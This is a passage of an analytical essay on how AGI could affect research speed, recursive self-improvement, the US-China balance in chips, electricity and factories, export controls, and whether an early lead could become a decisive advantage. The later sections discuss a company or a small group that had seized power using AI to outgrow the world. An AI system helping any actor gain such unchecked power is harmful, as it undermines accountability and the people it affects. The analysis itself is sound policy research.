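Some research results take much longer to test than others. A computer can check a formal proof, and a programmer can run new software immediately, although some faults appear only after months of use. An aircraft has to fly in bad weather and survive years of wear. Doctors testing a drug have to wait to see whether patients recover, and a six-month trial would miss a side effect that takes three years to appear.

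AGI could still shorten the testing stage by reducing the number of tests needed. If engineers usually build five prototypes and spend a year testing each one, an AI that got the design right on the second attempt would save three years. Similarly, an AI that picked better drug candidates would waste fewer trials on failures. A country could also run more tests at once. With enough patients and clinics, for example, it could run ten times as many seven-year drug trials. It would still wait seven years for the first extra drugs, but after that ten times as many would arrive each year. Such a delay would matter most to a government that needed a weapon before a war began.

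*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies the same idea to research budgets. (The Jones in the previous section is Charles Jones, another economist.) About two-thirds of US research spending pays for people and a third for equipment, materials and buildings. In the model, if machines became infinitely good at everything they already do in research, progress per dollar would rise only 2.25-fold, because people would still do the rest. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, and telescopes, centrifuges and other equipment still did the other half, the gain would be 1.44-fold.

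Having machines take over researchers' tasks matters much more. If infinitely productive machines did a quarter of what researchers now do, progress could speed up at most fourfold. If they did 90 per cent, the limit would be 225-fold, assuming that all laboratory equipment also became infinitely productive. If half of the equipment and materials stayed as they are, the same formula would give a limit of about 18-fold, or 36-fold if machines took over every human task.

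These figures use a bottleneck setting equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same value used in the calculations about office work and bricklayers. A study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields found that the typical field is near this value, but it measured how people in research teams depend on each other, not how scientists depend on machines. Benjamin Jones points out that his computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the understanding of economics has not advanced nearly as fast.

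The example is less persuasive for AGI. Charles Jones points out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AGI could by definition do most of that too, so the experience with narrow research tools probably understates what it could do. Lab work is a better reason to doubt that AGI would make research much faster, since experiments still depend on equipment and cells take time to divide, however intelligent the researcher is.

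Slower fields would limit the growth of the economy as a whole. But in a military rivalry, one breakthrough in submarine detection could matter a great deal even if medicine and construction barely changed.

### AI research that improves its own researchers

A better AI model can help design the next one, which can then help more. This process is often called recursive self-improvement, but people use that term for anything from slight feedback to full autonomy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, prefer "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if a laboratory adds no people or chips. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee such acceleration, because progress could still become slower and slower if each improvement was harder to find than the last.

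Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the loop could overcome these diminishing returns if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. This condition follows from the idea production function if A now stands for the efficiency of AI software. Suppose doubling A also doubles research effort, because the same chips can then do twice as much AI research. The pace of discovery is then proportional to A^(λ+φ), and A's growth rate rises if λ + φ is greater than 1.

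A small difference in the exponents determines whether efficiency doubles faster or more slowly over time. Suppose they add up to 1.1 and the first doubling takes a year. Each later doubling then takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, and efficiency rises a thousandfold in seven and a half years, compared with about 180-fold if every doubling took a year. If the exponents add up to 0.9, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last.

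The main objection is that automated researchers need computing power for their experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used an estimated 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If a typical experiment occupies 1,000 chips for a week, a laboratory with 10,000 chips can run ten a week, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. Running the automated researchers also takes chips, which may leave fewer for experiments.

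Eth and Davidson consider this objection, along with the months it takes to train a new model, and think there may be ways around both. More efficient algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so each round of research might take less time than the last. Better researchers could also learn more from each experiment. It is unclear how far skill can replace computing power, and one attempt to estimate this, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, was inconclusive.

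A further difficulty is that many algorithmic improvements have helped large models more than small ones. By one estimate, they have made early-stage training about 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. A laboratory that stopped adding chips might therefore get little benefit from new algorithms. However, researchers may have found improvements for large models because their employers kept building larger models, and might have found others if the supply of chips had been fixed. If chips turn out to be the limit, automating AI research would most help countries that already have plenty of them.

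### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate by multiplying three quantities, whose product has to exceed 1:

- how much software efficiency improves as research effort grows
- how much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes as its software grows more efficient

They use 1 for the first, because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last, measuring capability with an index compiled by Epoch AI. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

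They found almost no direct evidence on the middle quantity, so they estimated it from a survey. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and engineers at Anthropic have since said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. That is less than the required 15 per cent a point, which would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

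The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would be only about 4 per cent a point. Faster work by engineers also raises total research effort less than proportionally, because research needs chips as well as labour.

The threshold is uncertain too. The figure of 1 for the first quantity assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but a 2026 estimate that covers all stages of training puts the gain at ten times. Changing only that figure would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and Anthropic's 9 per cent would exceed it. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would push the threshold back up. The effect of each point is probably rising as well, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did more for research than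 the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The finding that feedback is not yet strong enough is reasonable, but it depends on a few poorly measured numbers. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors described the calibration as very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration might also be too narrow to help a government much. AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers can be checked quickly and clearly, such as making a program run faster. Those skills are useful for improving AI but may not carry over to treating patients or planning a military campaign. Improvements can also run out. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the software's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress is rapid until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

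### What AI has contributed so far

Most of the evidence on AI research comes from companies that sell AI, and it concerns today's systems, not AGI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This figure should be read with caution, because in the studies of coding tools in the previous section, the amount of code grew much faster than the number of finished products.

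Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This comparison is more relevant than the number of lines of code Claude writes, because choosing what to try next is the part of research that sceptics most often say only people can do. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and a model that makes the better choice more often may still be unable to run a research programme.

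In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart of daily AI spending by its median researcher, which rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, spending would reach $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. A company probably wouldn't spend that much on a tool it considered useless, but these figures measure AI use rather than research output.

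METR ran a more independent test, based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that people had spent about 16 hours, worth about $2,500, on each further 1 per cent improvement, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a version from March 2026 that people had already heavily improved. Each model had a budget of up to $10,000, enough at METR's estimated rate to pay people for gains of about 4 per cent. The models made only small contributions. The test was hard because most of the easy improvements had already been made, but frontier laboratories face the same problem.

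*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. Many observers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, say that AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest problems. If so, a laboratory's first gains from AI will be larger than its later ones, and each new model will help mainly by solving slightly harder problems.

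Other tests of AI on research tasks give mixed results, and an AGI would have to do well on all of them. In one study, experts rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. Four attempts to have AI do research on its own revealed weaknesses in choosing what to study and in doing the work. Companies' own tests show AI beating people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often failing to find the cause of a complicated fault.

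Forecasters disagree about how soon that will make a difference. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that the growth rate of the computing power and algorithmic efficiency behind AI would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because an AI might be able to build its successor without tripling that growth rate.

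### What governments can speed up

Governments own many of the facilities that researchers have to wait to use, including missile ranges, wind tunnels and particle accelerators, and they write the rules for drug trials. Suppose that three of the missile engine's five years of testing are spent waiting for a free test stand. Before AGI, building more stands would cut the project from ten years to seven, or by 30 per cent. Once AGI has removed the five years of design, the same stands would cut it from five years to two, or by 60 per cent. Test facilities therefore become more valuable when AGI speeds up design, and a government that spent its whole science budget on AI would miss much of the benefit.

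President Trump launched the US Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, and to review its capacity for robotic laboratories in which AI directs the experiments. China's State Council put science first among the fields in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which calls for scientific AI models and smarter research facilities. Both documents set out intentions, so they are not evidence of faster science. The best test of either programme is whether new materials, medicines and engines pass their physical trials sooner, though the country would still have to manufacture them in quantity.

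## Chips, electricity and factories: who holds the inputs?

AI workers and scientists would run on specialised chips, in data centres that draw as much electricity as cities. The computing power a country has for running AI therefore limits how many of them it can employ at once. The United States has much more of it than China, but China has much more industry. Both depend on chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan.

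### What limits an AI at work

An AI model reads and writes in tokens, fragments averaging about three-quarters of a word. To write a token, the chips have to read the whole model out of memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that takes up 500 gigabytes, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The rack can read the model in just under a thousandth of a second, so it could write about 1,150 tokens a second for a single user. But one reading can serve many users at once, and with about 870 users the rack could in theory write some 670,000 tokens a second. Beyond that, the processors are fully occupied and adding users only slows everyone down. Based on a comparison with real systems, Epoch AI lowers its estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second per rack.

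The chips also have to store and reread notes on the text each user has supplied, so long texts cut output sharply. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second if every request came with 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if it came with 128,000. An AI engineer working from a drone's full specifications would be at the slow end of that range. A country therefore needs fast memory as well as processors, above all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Counting processors alone can mislead. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

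### From megawatts to workers

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the computing equipment in the data centre of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 megawatts of power, somewhat more than the city of San Diego draws on average. The data centre's chips have the computing power of 1.11 million H100s, or about 1,175 H100s per megawatt. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is the usual unit of measurement.

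The next steps are much less certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* credits OpenAI with 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models in 2025, enough for 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day, with a best guess of 19 trillion. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour, which comes to as many as 8 million for a working day. Applied to Colossus 2, these figures give:

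| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 946 MW | 946 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 1.11 million | 1.11 million | 1.11 million |
| Share of chips running AI workers | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Tokens per H100-equivalent per day | 21 million | 40 million | 208 million |
| Tokens for one human working day | 8 million | 2.7 million | 240,000 |
| AI workers | 1.3 million | 16 million | 960 million |

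The low case assumes that the owner, like OpenAI, keeps more than half of its chips for training and experiments. The 2.7 million tokens in the middle case follow from Epoch AI's best guess that OpenAI could deploy 7 million workers. The high answer is more than 700 times the low one.

Other estimates favour the lower part of the range. *Compute as People*, by caseymilkweed, estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work on tasks that current models can already do. At that rate, Colossus 2 could do the work of about 6.7 million people on eight-hour shifts. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the whole world's total at only 6.8 million AI workers. It assumes that each one writes about 2.9 million tokens in eight hours, almost the same as in the middle case, so the two estimates differ over how many tokens the chips can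 produce. Its 6.8 million workers, all working at once, would write 680 million tokens a second, close to Epoch AI's figure for requests with very long texts.

Even the low case would supply the million programmers that Mitre asked senators to imagine, provided that AGI needed no more computing power than today's models, though it might need far more. Comparisons between countries are more reliable, because they don't depend on knowing how much computing power each AI worker needs. If two countries run equally efficient AI, the one with seven times the computing power can run seven times as many AI workers, whether the totals are in the millions or the billions.

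### American chips, Chinese factories

| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power installed since 2022 | 72% of world total | about 10% |
| AI chips made by the leading designer, 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 23 million | 0.88 million |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | about 4,400 TWh | about 10,000 TWh |
| New industrial robots, 2024 | about 34,000 | about 295,000 |
| Share of world manufacturing | about 17% | about 28% |
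| Share of merchant ships built | about 0.1% | over half |

Computing power and advanced chips mainly determine how much cognitive work a country can automate. Robots, factories and shipyards determine its physical output. Automated cognitive work and physical production both need electricity.

The shares of computing power come from customs records analysed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and other ways of counting give different results. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would be about 15 per cent of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. America's lead is therefore at least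 four- or fivefold and perhaps much larger.

Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's computing power and rent much of it out, including to foreigners. The US government could therefore end up with few AI workers in a crisis unless it could requisition chips or outbid other customers. One commenter on *Counting AGIs*, a forum post about how many AGIs could run at once, expected a company with AGI to make so much money that it would soon rent most of the world's chips. Another replied that existing contracts would slow it down.

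The gap is wider in chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power is less than 4 per cent of that of Nvidia's. Google's chips widen the American lead. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it shipped chips with the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100s.

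A shortage of memory limits Huawei's AI chip production for now. China's main contract chipmaker, SMIC, can probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively expected SMIC to process 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month in 2026, and Huawei needed at most 20,000 of them. But Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand. By then the lower performance of each Huawei chip will matter more, since SMIC can fit only half as many transistors into a square millimetre as Taiwan's TSMC.

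Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Huawei does link hundreds of chips into large systems, and China has the electricity to run them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* suggests that this approach takes more power and money. The Huawei data centre it describes, in Inner Mongolia, gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, less than half as many as Colossus 2 in Memphis. Each H100-equivalent costs about $79,000, compared with $32,000 at Colossus 2. China could probably bear the extra cost of power and buildings, but it can't yet make enough of even the weaker chips.

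China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its output is growing faster. It rose by roughly 600 terawatt-hours in 2024, enough to run the computing equipment of about 70 data centres like Colossus 2 for a year. The United States has enough electricity in total for a large AI workforce. Even in the low case, matching its roughly 170 million workers with AI would take about 125 gigawatts, or a quarter of average American generation, excluding cooling. Getting that much power to particular sites quickly is harder. Colossus 2's owner installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval faster there.

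The amount of electricity AI labour would need depends mostly on how many tokens a day's work takes, as *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* emphasises. If AGI took ten times as many tokens as in the low case, matching the American workforce would require more electricity than the United States generates. China's faster growth in electricity generation would then matter a great deal, once China had the chips to use the power.

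China is well ahead in physical production. It installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the source of the robot figures in the table. The figures for electricity, manufacturing and ships are rounded from official and industry statistics. Chinese companies also make most of the world's small civilian drones, and industry estimates usually give one of them, DJI, around 70 per cent of the market. Drone factories can switch to military models far more easily than a country can build such factories from nothing, though civilian sales are a poor guide to the size of an air force.

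The office-work and bricklaying formula from the section on labour shows why a lead in chips need not bring a lead in output. Suppose country A has 7 units of cognitive capacity and 1 of physical capacity, and country B has 1 and 1.6. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, A produces 1.75 and B produces 1.23. But if B doubles its cognitive capacity to 2, it produces 1.78 and overtakes A, although A still has 3.5 times as much cognitive capacity. Doubling its chips would raise A's output by only 7 per cent, while doubling its factories would raise it by 78 per cent. The ratios resemble those between the United States and China, but they treat chips as the only source of cognitive work, which is a large simplification. China has a great many engineers, so until AI does most of the thinking, America's real advantage in cognitive capacity is smaller than seven to one.

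### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the controls to more countries, weaker chips and more equipment, partly to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. These rules covered chips that crossed a border, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre.

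On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close that gap. As The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that sells large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, enough for some 11,000 AI workers on the middle estimate above. If a data centre's operator won't identify its customers, the supplier is presumed to have known it needed a licence. Centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

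The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. It formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers but which the government never enforced. Officials will decide data-centre licences case by case, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, so it could be strict or lenient in practice. It may also change for political reasons. The department issued it on the day President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens technology restrictions before such meetings.

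The controls have clearly limited how much computing power China has, though nobody knows how much it would have bought without them. But Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Trade records support this. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented foreign chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. The November rule may lower that share.

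Chinese companies have kept producing strong models despite the controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others used banned Blackwell chips to develop their latest models. But training a model takes one large group of chips for a few months, while using AGI across an economy would take chips in every industry, all the time. Even if the controls fail to stop China from building AGI, they could still limit how much work AGI does there.

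The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the export controls. It calculates that selling China three million H200s, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, since three million H200s have more than three times the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The paper also says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's 2026 output.

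The controls might also become less effective. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, before 2030. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post about Huawei's large linked systems, thinks China might have them soon after that, just as American data centres run short of power, and could then overtake the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects a slower change, in which China's share of world AI computing power rises from 11 to 15 per cent by 2031.

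### Suppliers neither side can replace

TSMC makes most of the chips in American data centres. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Japan supplies other chipmaking tools and materials. China has relied on several of the same firms. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

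A war over Taiwan would therefore stop most new AI chips from reaching either side. Existing data centres could keep running, so the United States would start with far more AI workers. But the world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so after a year without deliveries, a country that had expected to keep pace would have less than a third of the computing power it had planned for. China's wider economy might suffer more. Epoch AI traced chips through the industries that use them and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as the United States.

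America is trying to reduce its dependence. The Taipei Times (2025) cites an industry forecast that planned investments would give the United States almost 30 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips by 2032, compared with 2 per cent for China. The Chinese figure looks too low given SMIC's expansion, and planned factories don't always open. A new American chip factory would still need Dutch machines and Japanese materials.

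China has leverage of its own over raw materials. RIETI's *AI Supply Chains* points to China's export controls on gallium, germanium and heavy rare earths, all of which chipmakers need. Motors for drones and robots also use rare-earth magnets. The controls have not directly reduced chip production so far, but China could cause severe disruption if it stopped exports altogether.

### What other states can bargain with

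Most countries will never build the most advanced AI. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, argues that they have the most to lose from it, because the US government can tax and regulate the American companies that build it and other governments mostly can't. They could also lose access to it. Leicht recounts that when Anthropic first released its Mythos model in 2026, no firms or governments outside the United States got access, and that Washington intervened when the company wanted to change that. A few American firms got a two-month head start. The administration later used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, in effect cutting off the rest of the world from another model, Claude Fable 5.

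A two-month delay would hardly matter to a hospital or a shipyard, but Leicht worries about areas such as cyber defence and financial trading, where AIs compete directly and a good model is not enough if the opponent has a better one. He expects many governments to respond by favouring domestic AI. Their firms would then have worse tools and become less competitive, so the firms would need protection too. People in these countries might live better than they do now, but as the countries' share of the world economy shrank, they would become less able to refuse a stronger state's demands. Leicht compares these countries to an eighteenth-century society that kept improving its sailing ships and missed the Industrial Revolution.

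Leicht explicitly assumes that AI progress continues and that American developers collect most of the gains. The second assumption is doubtful if physical work stays scarce. If income is initially split equally between cognitive and physical work, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, a tenfold increase in cognitive work raises physical work's share from 50 to 91 per cent. Countries with advanced factories, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, could then charge high prices for what they make. They would lose that advantage once the United States or China had built enough robots and factories, which by Binder's estimates could take several years.

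Makers of chips and chipmaking equipment have more immediate leverage, but using it would be risky. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, American data centres would keep running, and Washington would have time to retaliate. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan also rely on their alliances with the United States for protection. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that US senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on China's chipmakers. These suppliers would be in a stronger position if they negotiated together.

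Other states can offer money, land and electricity. The United Arab Emirates has done well this way: under amendments of July 2026, US officials work from a presumption that they will approve most of its requests for advanced chips. Malaysia also attracted data centres, but now needs American licences for the chips to fill them. *Europe 2031* forecasts that Europe will own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2031. A European government could afford a centre like Colossus 2, which cost about $36 billion, but it would still need American permission to run the best American models there, unless it could copy them or use openly released ones.

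## Does an early lead grow or shrink?

A country that deployed AGI before its rivals would have an early lead, or first-mover advantage. Followers have often narrowed such leads by buying, copying or stealing the new technology. AGI might break that pattern if the leader grew faster the further ahead it got. Whether that happened would depend mainly on how quickly the leader's economy could double and how long its rivals would take to copy its technology.

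### How a gap in years becomes a gap in size

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the piece speculative and says he holds his conclusions lightly.

If the American and British economies both grow by 3 per cent a year, an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size. Davidson supposes that once a country can build its own workers, its growth becomes superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises as the economy expands. If each country's growth rate depends only on the size of its own economy, the bigger economy grows faster and its lead widens every year.

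He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k × Y. If k is 0.001 and countries A and B start at 30 and 20, they develop like this:

| Year | Output of A | Output of B | A relative to B | Growth rate of A | Growth rate of B |
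|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 3% | 2% |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.25 | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 | 30% | 5% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 | 300% | 5.9% |

B grows throughout, and by year 30 it is growing at 5 per cent a year, much faster than at the start. It follows the same curve as A, always about 17 years behind, but A's output doubles faster and faster, so the 17-year lag spans more doublings as time passes. The last row can't be taken literally, because the formula gives A infinite output four months after year 33.

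Davidson also estimates how fast growth would have to become for a leading country to far outproduce its rival. At today's growth rate of 3 per cent a year, a country whose economy is 50 per cent bigger than its rival's is 14 years ahead. If the rival stays 14 years behind and both economies come to double every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead. Its economy will then be 128 times as big as its rival's and produce over 99 per cent of their combined output. Davidson thinks even faster doublings are plausible, though most economists disagree.

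The premise that bigger economies grow faster fits world history better than the histories of individual countries. By Davidson's own figures, Britain produced only about 1 per cent of world output in 1500, yet it industrialised first. Size could matter more after AGI, because a large economy could build more chips and robots, but it would still have to organise itself to do so.

### Trade, missing parts and precedent

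Trade also affects which economy counts as the largest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded with each other, they would form an economy three times as large and would outgrow the United States. Davidson accepts this and concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

He thinks AGI might get the United States there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce 72 per cent of the total, and the same rise would give China two-thirds. The comparison is loose because Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a very low share.

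The United States and its allies may already produce more than half of world output. Davidson's rounded figures are 25 per cent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia, or 50.5 in all. But by his equation, if the bloc is growing at 3 per cent a year, it is only about eight months ahead of the rest of the world combined. For an eight-month lead to grow into a 99 per cent share of world output, economies would have to double about every five weeks.

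No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would leave each side's share unchanged. An economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in 19 months. He thinks gradual decoupling is more likely, or a deal in which the leader uses the threat of ending trade to get terms that preserve its lead.

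That reply assumes equal losses. Suppose the leader produces 60 per cent of world output, and the break cuts its output by two-thirds but the others' by only a third. The leader's share would fall to 43 per cent, and the others would be on course to outgrow it. The others would lose access to the leader's AI, so their losses might well be larger, but nobody has worked out the figures.

Outgrowing the world would also set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. The 51 might foresee this and never begin. Davidson suggests they might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make binding promises. He finds two other replies more persuasive. A shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. But the second of these applies only to a single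 country, and today only a bloc has half of world output. Its members would have to trust each other's future governments for as long as the plan took.

### Could the leader keep its technology to itself?

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion, the spread of technology by sale, imitation, publication or theft. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. He notes that when OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, a published chart of its performance made similar systems much easier to build. He also notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model. If a company sells access to its AI, customers can train their own models on its answers. Rivals can buy phones or robots and take them apart. They could also steal a model, since one as large as Kimi K2.6 would fit on a portable drive.

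Much of the diffusion would come from the leading country's own companies. AGI would supply cognitive work, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI firms would therefore make a lot of money by selling their services abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI directs workers in German factories as they build advanced robots, and the robots and much of the know-how end up in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but the United States would be poorer in the short term and might lose the business to Chinese AI firms.

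So he thinks a country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. In the most likely version, a bloc of America and its allies would extend its export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try this.

A company could keep secrets more easily than a country, because one management decides what to sell. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before others catch up. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. He thinks this unlikely but not absurd. If it happened, the company might hold the advantage instead of its home government.

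In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used historical analogies to argue that even gradual AI progress could give one project a decisive lead. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he argues that nobody gained such a lead in the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it. He thinks a single company could hoard its ideas about AI, and would need to keep them secret for only a few years or even months. But he adds that a project that hoards its ideas and sells nothing earns less and may lose to one that sells.

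Faster research strengthens the case that an early lead would grow. Suppose engineers need two years to buy a foreign machine, take it apart and make their own version. Today their copy is two years out of date. If the leader's AI does research a hundred times as fast as people, the copy is out of date by the equivalent of 200 years of human research. As AI replaces human researchers, spies also have fewer people to recruit.

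But this calculation is for human imitators. If they have AI almost as good as the leader's, they can copy much faster too, and working from an existing product is usually easier than inventing one. The result therefore depends heavily on whether followers have good AI of their own or can buy the leader's.

Davidson also argues that a country could extend its lead by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that seized most of the solar system's resources would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of those resources. But even a share proportional to its output could make a temporary lead permanent. Followers would otherwise catch up once technology stopped improving, but a country that had claimed 90 per cent of the resources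 while it was ahead would keep them.

### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Davidson's equation uses total output as its only explanatory variable, while Sytsma divides the lead into parts and examines when they reinforce each other. A leader has a decisive economic advantage if the gap will keep widening whatever the follower can feasibly do, even if the leader is only slightly ahead now. A leader with ten times its rival's income doesn't have this advantage if the gap is closing.

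The model tracks three gaps between a leading and a following bloc: x for the quality of technology, z for how much AI each deploys in its economy, and h for the hardware to run it. A fourth, y, is the resulting income gap. All are logarithms, so a gap of 0 means parity and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. They change each year as follows:

dx/dt = φ + λx × x + β × z

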